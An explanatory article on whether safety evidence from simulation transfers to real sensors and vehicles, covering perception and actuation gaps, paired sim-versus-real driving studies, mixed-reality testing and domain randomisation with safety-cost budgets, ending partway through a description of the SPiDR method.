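# Does safe behaviour learned or verified in simulation survive the move to real sensors?

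## What does it mean for safe behaviour to survive the move from rendered images to real sensors?

Engineers who build robots, self-driving cars and aircraft controllers do much of their work in simulation. A simulator is a program that computes how a machine would move and draws, or renders, the pictures its cameras would take. Engineers can crash a simulated car thousands of times without hurting anyone, and testing on real roads is slow. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that showing statistically that an automated car is about as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road. A change to the software can then require new evidence.

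The program under test, called a *policy* or controller, is usually a neural network and turns sensor readings into actions. When it first runs on a real camera, the evidence that it is safe often comes largely from rendered images. The differences between a simulated run and the corresponding real one are called the *reality gap*. Whether the evidence still holds for the real system depends on where those differences arise and on exactly what the builders claimed.

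### The closed loop

A little notation, adapted from Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, helps to locate the differences. Write s for the state of the machine and its surroundings. For a car braking behind a stationary obstacle, s is the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. The sensor turns the state into a reading h(s, ξ), where ξ stands for everything else that shapes the reading, such as lighting, weather and electronic noise. The policy u turns the reading into an action, and the physics f turns the state and the action into the next state, s′:

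s′ = f(s, u(h(s, ξ)))

The sensor then takes a reading of s′, and the cycle repeats, perhaps twenty times a second. This cycle is the *closed loop*, in which actions change the world and so change the next sensor reading.

A test on a fixed set of recorded images is open-loop, meaning that a wrong answer on one image has no effect on the next. In closed loop, the policy's actions change what the camera sees. If a network places a car 20 cm too far left in its lane, the policy steers right, and the next picture shows the road from a position that training may never have covered. *Physical AI* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that "a gap of any kind is amplified in closed loop," because feedback also corrects errors. A lane-keeping controller that errs left in one frame and right in the next will wander and come back, so the errors to worry about are those that persist from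 frame to frame.

### Perception and actuation

A simulator replaces both h and f with approximations. The *perception gap* is the part of the reality gap that comes from h. The same car at the same distance from the same obstacle gets a different sensor reading in reality than in simulation. The *actuation gap* is the part that comes from f. The same command in the same state produces a different motion, because the real motors, brakes, tyres and other physics differ from the simulated ones. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) divides the physics further, using "actuation" only for motors and the electronics that drive them, and "dynamics" for friction, contact and flexing parts. Its examples include motor lag, which most simulators leave out, and battery voltage that drops under load, which leaves a robot with less force available when it accelerates hardest.

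Aljalbout and colleagues also give the perception gap a formula, which in the present notation reads

G = E[ D( h_sim(s), h_real(s) ) ]

Here D is any measure of how much two readings differ, and E is the average over the states that the real machine visits. Each reading still includes the variation from ξ. They add that G need not be zero, because a policy that is robust to the differences can still behave well. For safety, though, an average is an awkward measure, because G can be small even when the simulation has a serious defect. For example, a simulated camera might match the real one on 999 frames in a thousand but fail to reproduce the one frame in which the real camera is blinded.

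A test described as "tested on real hardware" may involve no real camera, because experiments can mix physical and simulated parts. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a physical control computer can process simulated images, and that a real car can drive among virtual traffic.

### What a real sensor adds

A robotics simulator typically renders a scene as a sharp, noise-free image. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) observe in *VisionSIM* that a real camera pointed at the same scene might produce heavy motion blur because its shutter stayed open too long. A real camera also adds random noise, and its pixels saturate above a certain brightness, registering only their maximum value and losing detail. Lenses add flare and coloured fringes. Many sensors record an image row by row, which makes fast-moving objects look bent. Automatic exposure brightens or darkens the whole picture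 when a car enters a tunnel, and compression, where the system uses it, discards fine detail before the image reaches the network.

Simulators can imitate some effects of a real camera. CARLA's *Cameras and sensors*, a manual page for a widely used driving simulator, lists lens flare, grain and automatic exposure among the effects users can switch on. Their stated purpose is "a more realistic feel", which is a looser standard than matching a particular lens. Aljalbout and colleagues report that many simulators simulate noise as random errors of a fixed average size, while real sensor noise varies with the scene, the temperature and the motion of the machine, and carries over from one moment to the next.

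Real lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, differs from its simulated version in other ways. A basic simulator traces each beam to the first surface in its path and reports the exact distance. On a real device, some beams never return because the surface scatters or absorbs too much of the light. Car windows are a common case. Real lidar also records the intensity of each return, which depends on the material and angle of the surface. Simulators built on graphics engines either omit intensity or approximate it with rules of thumb, according to *NIDAR* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Jungerman and colleagues describe how a real lidar aimed at a highly reflective object, such as a road sign, may report a phantom obstacle in front of it.

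A network can come to depend on a feature of simulated lidar scans that is easy to overlook, such as the fact that every beam returns. *DRUM* (Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on simulated scans to label which points belong to cars and which to pedestrians, then tested it on real scans. The score for cars is the number of points correctly labelled as car, as a share of all points that were labelled as car or should have been. With no missing returns in the training scans, this score was 1.1%. Deleting simulated points at random, at the average rate at which real returns go missing, raised it to 55.2%, and raised the equivalent score for pedestrians from 2.4% to 25.1%. These are open-loop results, meaning that the network labelled recorded data and did not control a vehicle.

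Besides building better sensor models, engineers commonly deal with the perception gap in two ways. *Domain randomisation* trains the policy across many randomly varied simulations, so that reality looks like one more variation. An *image translator* is a model trained to turn rendered images into realistic ones, or to make real images look rendered.

### A car that brakes at 27 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 400 / 16 = 25 m. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the camera image, and when the estimate falls to 27 m, the car brakes fully until it stops. That leaves 2 m to spare.

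On rendered frames, the network overestimates distance by 0.5 m. The car brakes when the estimate is 27 m, so the true distance is 26.5 m and the car stops 1.5 m short of the obstacle. Every simulated run therefore ends in a safe stop. Suppose that glare from low sun on a real lens makes the same network overestimate distance by 3 m. With the same policy, the car starts braking at 24 m. The square of its speed at impact is 400 − 2 × 8 × 24 = 16, so it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

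The figures are invented but plausible. The emergency-braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use has a top deceleration of about 7.9 m/s², and distance estimates from the three networks they tested were off by 0.17 to 0.38 m on average on held-out simulated frames. The calculation above ignores the time between frames. At twenty frames a second, the car travels a metre between readings, which can use up to half of the 2 m margin.

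Random noise of the same size would be less dangerous. If the reading varied by up to 3 m in either direction, independently at each frame, at least one reading would usually be too short before the car passed the 25 m mark, and the brakes would come on in time. Glare shifts the reading in the same direction at every frame. A simulator with independent noise could therefore include errors as large as the real ones and still fail to reproduce the crash.

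The actuation gap can cause a similar crash even when the camera's error is harmless. If the error stays at 0.5 m but worn tyres cut the deceleration to 7 m/s², the car still starts braking at 26.5 m but now needs 28.6 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.4 m/s. Someone who saw only the two crashes could not tell which gap caused which, and the two gaps need completely different remedies.

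In both versions, simulation shows no failure where the real system fails. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this *false confidence*. The opposite error, a *false alarm*, is a simulated failure that the real system does not have. For example, a crudely drawn lens flare might add 3 m to the reading in simulation, while the real lens, under a good hood, adds only half a metre. False alarms lead engineers to chase faults that exist only in the simulator, while false confidence can let a car with an undetected fault onto the road.

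Glare is a hazard for real cameras. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the US road-safety regulator has stepped up an investigation of Tesla's camera-based driving system after crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. In some of these crashes, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, a function meant to detect impaired visibility failed to do so in time. The regulator did not compare the crashes with a simulator's predictions.

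### Three kinds of safety claim

"Safe in simulation" can mean three rather different things, and a real sensor undermines each in its own way.

A *verified* controller comes with a proof that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. In the notation above, the proof covers every starting state in one set and every ξ in another, and shows that no resulting sequence of states reaches a collision. For the braking car, the proof is one line. If the network reads e metres too long, braking starts at 27 − e metres, and the car stops in time as long as e is at most 2, again ignoring frame timing. The claim still holds on the real car if every reading from its camera belongs to the set the proof covers and its brakes perform as the proof assumes. Glare that produces e = 3 falls outside that set, so the proof is still valid but does not apply to the car that crashed.

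Nobody can write down such a bound on e directly for a real image network, because no formula describes what a camera will record. Proofs therefore replace the camera with a *perception surrogate*, a model that generates the images a camera might record in a given state. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces."

A *safety-tuned* policy makes a statistical claim. During training each step of a run carries a cost c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the training procedure looks for a policy that does its task well while keeping the expected total cost C under a budget d:

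C(u) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

The factor γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) defines safe transfer as the same inequality, with the same d, holding in the real environment. The definition was written for differences in physics, but it applies unchanged to differences in images.

Because C is an average, it depends on how often each condition occurs as well as on what happens in it. Suppose the budget allows one collision in 100 approaches, the car collides whenever there is glare and never otherwise, and the simulator includes glare in one approach in 200. In simulation, the policy then collides at half the rate the budget allows. A commuter who drives west every evening might encounter glare in one approach in 20, which would make that driver's collision rate five times the limit even though the simulator rendered glare accurately. Safety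 can also be preserved in this sense while the car still collides once in 100 real approaches, because the budget allows that rate.

A *safety filter* is a component, separate from the policy, that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to harm. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide it into three parts: a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the machine safe, and a rule for switching or blending between the two policies. The machine is guaranteed to stay safe, however bad the original policy is, if three conditions hold: it starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely, the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's check, and the fallback's own actions pass that check.

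In theory, the monitor has access to the true state. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* that the shapes, positions and speeds of obstacles are unavailable on a real robot, so the filter has to assess safety from onboard sensors. For a filter, "preserved" therefore means that the monitor still separates safe actions from unsafe ones using real sensor readings, and that the fallback still works on the real machine.

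The braking car shows how this can fail. A natural monitor computes the spare distance, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance at the current speed, and orders full braking when it reaches zero. At 24 m and 20 m/s, the true spare distance is −1 m, so a collision is already unavoidable. If the monitor takes its distance from the same dazzled network, it computes 27 − 25 = +2 m. As long as the reading stays 3 m too long, the computed spare distance stays at +2 m while the car brakes, and the monitor never intervenes before the impact. A monitor using accurate radar would have ordered full braking at 25 m, just in time.

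## How often do safety results from simulation match those of the physical machine?

Measuring false confidence and false alarms requires paired tests, which run the same driving system through the same situation in simulation and on a real vehicle, then compare the outcomes case by case. Overall failure rates are a poor substitute because a simulator and a test track can both record one failure in five runs even if the failures never occur in the same situations.

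Much published work does not compare safety results from simulation with those of the physical machine. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that tests driving policies in unfamiliar situations inside the CARLA simulator, does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. Even studies about the reality gap often measure only one aspect of it. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 such studies and sorted their measurements into four families: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from two or more families, nine from three or more, and three from all four. Sensor comparisons appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. A study that compares only images can show that a simulated camera resembles a real one, but not whether the car would still stop in time.

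The reviewers also recorded what each study used as its standard of comparison. In 55 studies, the scene, the sensing and the vehicle control were all real, and 50 of those involved experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. Another 49 used a real scene and real sensing but had no vehicle control in the reference, so they could not check the closed loop. Fourteen compared one simulation with another, and 40 had no reference for any of the three. Fifteen studies proposed a way to reduce the gap without properly testing whether it worked. These counts cover only peer-reviewed papers from 2018 onwards, so they exclude companies' unpublished comparisons.

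The reviewers ask for published sets of paired runs, one in simulation and one on the physical machine, with counts of all four outcomes: a pass in both, a failure in both, a pass only in simulation, and a pass only on the machine. Three studies from the review give at least partial counts, one using a full-size car and two using model cars.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo detected obstacles by processing lidar data with neural networks, so the perception gap was mainly the difference between simulated and real lidar data. The team built a simulated replica of the California test track from laser scans and photographs.

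In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, stops, and then walks on. The team wrote this scenario in a formal language, one precise enough for a program to generate test cases from it. Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The safety rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian throughout the run.

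The program generated 1,294 simulated cases, and about 2% broke the rule. The team tested seven of these cases on the track: two unsafe in simulation, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setup took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day, which helps explain why there were only 23 runs.

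| Verdict in simulation | Real runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 |

Agreement was therefore 62.5% for the unsafe cases and 93.3% for the safe ones. The three safe runs in the top row are false alarms. The one unsafe run in the bottom row is a case of false confidence, because the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, centre to centre, although the simulated distance never fell below 5.85 m. These percentages don't show how likely agreement is for a randomly chosen case, because the team chose the cases deliberately and took three of the five safe ones from near the boundary, where disagreement is most likely.

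On the track, repeated runs of the same case produced both safe and unsafe results in three of the seven cases. A simulator that gives one verdict per case could therefore have matched the safe or unsafe result of at most 19 of the 23 runs, and this one matched 19. Some of the variation came from the test equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

The distances matched much less closely than the verdicts. In one case, the simulated car kept 4.8 m away from the pedestrian, while five real runs ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. In one run of a "comfortably safe" case, the real car came within 30 cm of breaking the rule. To separate the simulator's errors from those of the dummy, the team fed the pedestrian's actual timings from several track runs back into the simulator and ran each case five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance,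 which reflects the worst mismatch in position or timing. A path that is 1 m off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart, while repeated simulations of the same case were 1 to 4 apart. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator's physics did not capture the effect of driving slightly uphill.

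The one actual collision was a perception failure. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, inched forward hesitantly, and hit it. The simulator had also marked this case unsafe, but the team diagnosed causes only for the track runs, so the simulated car may have come too close for a different reason. The team attributed four of the other five unsafe runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. The high agreement is therefore better evidence about planning faults, which depend less on realistic sensor data, than about perception. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driving companies, described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. The study concludes that a simulator adequate for testing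 planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

### Matching steering, different paths

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) focused on the camera in *Mind the Gap!*. They used a Donkey Car, which is an open-source model car at one-sixteenth scale, an 11 m indoor track, and simulated copies of both. They matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real one. Three different networks steered the car using only camera images.

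The researchers trained two copies of each network, one on 30 laps of human driving in simulation and the other on 30 laps of human driving on the real track. No network trained on rendered images was tested on real ones, so the study compares two testing programmes and provides little evidence about how a policy trained in simulation would behave with a real camera.

All six copies could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then degraded the images in software as the car drove, using 19 effects such as fog, blur, noise and altered brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, that made 285 settings, and the car drove one lap per setting in each world. The researchers gave each lap a severity score from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track in the first section and not recovering.

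The scores were equal in 165 settings (58%), worse in reality in 76 (27%), and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). The simulated car completed a clean lap in 86 settings, and the real car left the track in 25 of those (29%). This failure rate is more useful than the overall comparison for deciding whether to trust a simulated pass.

Whether simulation overstated or understated safety also depended on how the image was degraded. With changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated cars completed 18 clean laps out of 45 and the real ones only 7. With compression or lower resolution, the real cars did slightly better, with 35 clean laps against 30. The first gap plausibly arose because light varies in a real room but not in the simulator, so the software changes added to existing variation only for the real cars. A general safety margin, such as assuming that reality is always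 a little harsher than simulation, would have been too small for the brightness, contrast and colour changes and unnecessary for compression and lower resolution.

Stocco and colleagues also found a way to choose which simulated passes to recheck. They ran each image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the spread of the steering outputs to measure uncertainty. Retesting only the settings with above-median uncertainty in simulation would have caught 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed, with about half the real laps.

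The results were different for deliberate attacks. The researchers computed a fixed pattern for each network that would push its steering to one side, and added it to the camera images. Across 36 settings, the effects were equally severe in simulation and reality in 20, more severe in simulation in 16, and more severe in reality in none. The researchers suggest that noise and variation in real images make such a pattern less effective, and conclude that simulation alone is enough for this kind of test. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than these counts suggest, because one of the three networks received the worst possible score in all 12 of its settings in both simulation and reality, so its real results could not have been worse. The researchers also added the pattern after the camera had taken the image, whereas an attacker on a road would probably have to put something in front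 of the lens.

In the study's tests of ordinary driving, with undamaged images, the networks' steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and in reality. The cars' positions in the lane differed for all three networks, though the difference was large for one, small for another and negligible for the third. The real cars drove less smoothly, with sharper and more frequent corrections.

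Matching steering is less surprising than it sounds. Any car that gets round the same track has to steer through the same bends, and the two copies of each network had the same design. But a distribution of steering angles contains no information about their order, and the order determines the path. At small angles, a car's sideways acceleration is roughly

a = v²δ / L

where v is its speed, δ is the steering angle in radians, and L is the distance between its axles. Take a model car with L = 17 cm, driving at 1.4 m/s, which was the top speed in the experiment. A steering angle of 5° then gives about 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the car steers 5° left for half a second and 5° right for the next half second, it ends up about 25 cm to the left. If it switches between the same two angles at every frame, 21 times a second, it drifts only about 2 cm. The distribution of steering angles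 is the same in both cases, but on a track 52 cm wide, the first car has reached the edge.

Delay has a similar effect. On the real car, the wheels respond to the network's output after a lag, which the simulator left out. With a lag of a tenth of a second, a car moving at 1.4 m/s travels 14 cm before a correction takes effect, so the steering angle is right for a position the car has already left. Measurement error may also account for a small part of the observed difference. The real car had no position sensor, so the researchers estimated its place in the lane from camera images, using a second network trained on the output of an image translator. These estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average.

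If the researchers had compared only the steering outputs, they would have wrongly concluded that the results transferred well. More generally, Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that even when each simulated component matches its physical counterpart, the whole system may not, because timing, feedback and errors that occur together affect how the components interact.

### Separating vision from physics

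Neither study could say how much of the disagreement came from sensors and how much from motors and tyres. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They used another Donkey Car, this time with a camera and a depth sensor that works like a short-range lidar, and tested it in four ways:

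- In *simulation*, both the car and its sensors were virtual.
- In the *vehicle-in-the-loop* tests, the real car drove on the real floor while a motion-capture system tracked it. The simulator rendered what the sensors would record at each position, and the driving system received only those rendered readings. The physics was real and the perception was not.
- In *mixed reality*, the real car used its real sensors, and the simulator added virtual obstacles to their readings.
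- In the *real* tests, the car, the sensors and the obstacles were all physical.

One driving system was a single network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate parts to group points from the depth sensor into obstacles, plan a path around them, and follow the path. In the easy scenario, the obstacles stood on straight sections in plain view. In the harder scenario, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. A third scenario used a different room, track, floor and background. The table gives failed runs out of total runs, where a failure is a collision or a departure from the lane.

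| System and scenario | Simulation | Real car, rendered sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-only, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera-only, harder | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera-only, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, harder | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

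The car failed in 5 of 29 simulated runs and 7 of 29 real ones. Although these totals are similar, the simulated and real failures occurred in different scenarios, so the simulator gave five false alarms and missed all seven real failures.

The cause of the mismatch is clearest for the modular system. In the harder scenario it failed four of its eight real runs, twice by hitting an obstacle and twice by leaving the lane, but none of its eight simulated runs. When the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the system completed all eight runs in both worlds. Planning, steering and braking were unchanged, so the fault lay in perception. The real depth sensor detected the obstacles late, whereas the simulated sensor gave ideal readings that hid the problem. With so few runs, chance cannot be ruled out entirely. If the failure rate were the same in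 both worlds, four failures among sixteen runs would all occur in the same world about one time in 13.

Supplying the true positions also brought the paths closer together. Their Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest separation between two paths traced from start to finish, fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

The vehicle-in-the-loop tests separate the effect of the images from that of the physics for a camera-only network, which has no separate perception part to bypass. In the harder scenario, the network failed all five runs in full simulation and all five in the real car with rendered images, but it failed none in the real car with real images. Replacing the simulated physics with real physics did not change the number of failures, so the rendered images caused them.

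The direction of that error depends on which images the researchers used to train the network. They used about 180,000 real images from the first room, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. For a policy trained on rendered images, the real images would be unfamiliar, and it might well pass in simulation and fail on the real car. In the second room, the real camera images were unfamiliar to the network too, and it left the lane in all three real runs but in none of the simulated ones. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's unchanging visuals, which did not reproduce the difference in appearance between the rooms. With the same network, the simulator therefore gave false alarms in the first room and missed real failures in the second, so no fixed correction can account for its bias.

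Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that perception contributed more to the differences in behaviour than physics did. The evidence is good for their model car, especially since the errors in its simulated physics were sizeable. In left turns, for example, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too short. But the conclusion may not hold for a full-size car. The model car averaged about 0.6 m/s in the throttle tests and needed only 18 cm to stop. The simulator underestimated that distance by 12%, or about 2 cm, which hardly matters indoors. The car in the earlier example needs 25 m to stop, so the same percentage error would be 3 m, more than its 2 m margin.

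Both model-car studies also took place indoors without traffic, and the obstacles in the 2025 study did not move. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's rendering was not fully photorealistic and may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, but they did not test either.

### Virtual obstacles in real sensor readings

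Mixed reality was the only method that matched the real failure counts in every row of the table. To add a virtual obstacle to a camera image, the simulator renders the obstacle alone, as seen from the real car's current position, and a mask of the pixels it covers. The software then lays those pixels over the real image. For the depth sensor, the software compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, so that nearer objects hide farther ones.

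Everything else in the readings remains real, including the light, the floor, the lane markings, the background and the sensor noise, which explains the results well. In the first room, the camera-only network received images mostly like those it had trained on, so the simulator's false alarms disappeared. In the second room, the real camera recorded the unfamiliar background missing from the simulation, and the failures reappeared. The modular system once again had to find obstacles in the output of an imperfect sensor. The physics was also right because the real car was driving.

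The researchers compared both blended and fully rendered sensor readings with real ones. On a standard index of image similarity, where 1 means identical, blended images with obstacles scored 0.93 and fully rendered ones 0.21. Blending also reduced the average error in the depth readings from about 11 cm to 4 cm. The image score is high partly because most of the pixels in a blended image come from the same real camera. The car's behaviour is better evidence. In the harder scenario, the modular system hit obstacles in the same place in mixed reality as in the real tests, but left the lane at slightly different points. With fully rendered readings, it failed at a different obstacle.

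The virtual obstacles lined up less well with real ones at a distance and near the edges of the image. The researchers placed real and virtual obstacles in the same positions and scored how much their outlines overlapped, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. For a pair of obstacles side by side, the score fell from 0.75 at 40 cm to 0.29 at 160 cm. A full-size car has to react to obstacles at much greater distances, and it drives outdoors, where a team cannot easily surround it with motion-capture cameras.

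Larger vehicles can still be tested in virtual surroundings. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) describes a system linking a physical vehicle by radio to CARLA and a traffic simulator. A "shadow" copy in the simulation follows the vehicle's motion, and the platform's commands control the physical vehicle. Such a link brings real brakes and tyres into a test with virtual traffic, but it reduces the perception gap only if the driving system also reads the vehicle's own sensors.

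Even with real sensors, the obstacle in mixed reality is still rendered. It is not affected by the real lens's glare or blur, and a virtual pedestrian in dark clothing reflects no laser light. Mixed reality is therefore well suited to testing whether a real background, real noise or real physics upsets a driving system. It is much less suited to finding failures like the collision on the California track, where the lidar-based system failed to detect the object it had to avoid.

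## Does domain randomisation keep a safety limit respected in the real world?

No single correction would have fixed the simulator in the model-car tests. Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training instead of correcting it, and this often makes robots much better at their tasks. It is harder to establish whether it also keeps a safety measure, such as the number of collisions, within a fixed limit. The best evidence that a modified version can do so comes from robots that did not steer by camera.

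### What engineers vary

Two early papers shaped the method. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid obstacles using only rendered images of corridors with random wall textures, lighting and furniture. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table. They gave each training image its own textures, irrelevant objects and number of lights. They also moved the virtual camera to a random point in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box and turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) in each direction.

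Visual randomisation has changed little since. *GS-Playground* (2026), which describes a simulator for robot learning, shifts each camera by up to 2 cm along each axis, rotates it by up to 5°, and alters brightness, contrast and exposure. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) adds random zoom and pixel noise.

Engineers can randomise physics in the same way, by varying friction, mass, motor strength or the delay between a reading and the action that follows. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the aim is then different. The policy should act the same when the wallpaper changes, but it often needs to act differently when the physics changes, as when a car has to brake earlier on ice.

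There are two good reasons to expect visual randomisation to help. If the walls are brick in one run and pink carpet in the next, colour stops being a useful clue to where they are, and the network has to rely on a feature that changes less, such as the line where wall meets floor. Sadeghi and Levine also argue that wider variation makes some simulated scenes more likely to share the properties of real ones. But neither argument applies to an effect that the simulator never varies. If no training image contains lens glare, training cannot correct a network that misjudges distance in glare.

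Choosing the ranges takes care because narrow ones may exclude real conditions and wide ones can destroy information the task needs. Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023), in *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, chose theirs using an easier substitute task. They trained networks to locate three coloured cubes, tested each network on 250 real photographs, and kept the ranges that gave the smallest errors. Large colour shifts made the networks confuse one cube with another. Small changes in camera position helped, but large ones hurt. With 20,000 training images, the full set of randomisations cut the average error in the standard scene from 7.55 cm to 0.95 cm, and 100,000 images reduced it to 0.48 cm.

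This procedure needs real photographs, even though the networks never train on them. It also selects ranges by average error, so a rare condition that matters for safety has little influence on the choice unless it appears in many of the photographs.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved limits on how much reward a policy can lose when it moves to reality. They treat the simulator as a set of M worlds with different physics, and suppose that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across all of them. The policy then runs in the real world for H steps and can earn up to 1 at each step. Its shortfall is the reward that the best possible policy for the real world would earn, minus what this one earns. In the basic case,

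shortfall ≤ k T √( M³ H log(MH) )

Here k is a constant, and T is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. The limit grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer. The policy uses its early steps to identify which world it is in and then acts accordingly, so it needs a memory of earlier steps.

The result holds only if the real world is one of the M simulated worlds. This is a strong condition because varying a simulator's settings cannot add an effect that its equations lack. For example, no choice of friction will reproduce the motor lag that most simulators leave out. For an infinite set of worlds, the theory requires a reasonable share of them to be close to reality and the policy to earn similar rewards in neighbouring worlds. The policy also observes the true state, so the theorem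 covers physics but not cameras.

The theorem also requires T to be finite, which means the machine can always get back to where it was. A car cannot do this after a serious crash, so the theorem excludes the events that a safety limit is meant to prevent. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the shortfall can grow at the worst possible rate, in proportion to H.

Even where the conditions hold, the limit is loose. With ten worlds, T = 10 steps and k = 1, the formula improves on the trivial limit of H only for runs longer than about 1.7 million steps, or nearly a day at twenty steps a second.

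Some of that looseness comes from averaging. If some policy falls short by at most B in every world, the randomised policy's average shortfall is also at most B, because it has the best average reward. But all of that shortfall could occur in a single world, possibly the real one, where it could be as large as M × B.

### Ten simulated worlds

Safety costs have the same problem. Suppose a team trains a delivery robot in ten simulated worlds that differ only in how slippery the floor is. The robot's expected cost is 0 in nine of them and 0.5 in the slipperiest. The mean is 0.05, within a budget of 0.1. But if the real floor is like the tenth, the expected cost is 0.5, five times the budget. The simulator included this floor and computed its cost correctly, but averaging it with the nine safer floors hid the violation.

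Adding more simulated worlds does not prevent the cost in one of them from exceeding the safety limit. If the mean cost over N equally likely worlds is at most d, the cost in any one of them can still be as high as N × d. With a limit of d = 0.1, the cost in one world could reach 1 if there are ten worlds and 100 if there are a thousand, unless the cost cannot go that high.

An obvious remedy is to require the policy to meet the limit in every simulated world. Some methods of this kind come with proofs, but As and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually require substantial changes to the training procedure and are difficult to scale up. These methods also don't protect against an error that all the simulated worlds share.

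An example from As and colleagues, with figures filled in, illustrates such a shared error. A machine can choose a bold action or a cautious one, and either may lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost. In every simulated world, the bold action leads there 55% of the time and the cautious one 50%, and the safety limit corresponds to 55%. In reality, the figures are 60% and 55%. Training selects the bold action because it earns more and just meets the limit in simulation, so the machine exceeds the limit in reality. The simulated worlds are all alike, so averaging does not cause the failure. A much smaller error would also put the machine over the limit, because training for reward tends to push a policy right up to it.

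### Adding a penalty for disagreement

SPiDR, the training method that As and colleagues propose, creates a margin that is larger where the simulators are less reliable. It starts from an upper limit on the real cost of a policy u:

C_real(u) ≤ average of C_sim(u) + γL / (1 − γ) × average of W

The first average is the cost over the randomised simulators, which ordinary domain randomisation already keeps under budget. W is how far the simulator's prediction of the next state is from the real one, and it is averaged over the states and actions the policy encounters in simulation. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. As before, the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight.

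The formula multiplies prediction errors by γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. Suppose the state is just a position and the expected future cost rises by at most 1 per metre. An average prediction error of 1 mm per step then adds about 0.1 to the upper limit on the real cost, which would use up the robot's entire budget in the ten-worlds example.

Nobody can compute W without data from the real machine. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators, in the following steps:

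1. Create a batch of simulated worlds with randomly chosen physics, and give each one a group of n companion worlds.
2. Run the policy in each world. At every step, give the same state and action to the n companions and collect the next state that each predicts.
3. Calculate the variance of those predictions for each component of the state, and add the variances together. Call the total v.
4. Replace the step's cost c with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and continue the run from the main world's own next state.
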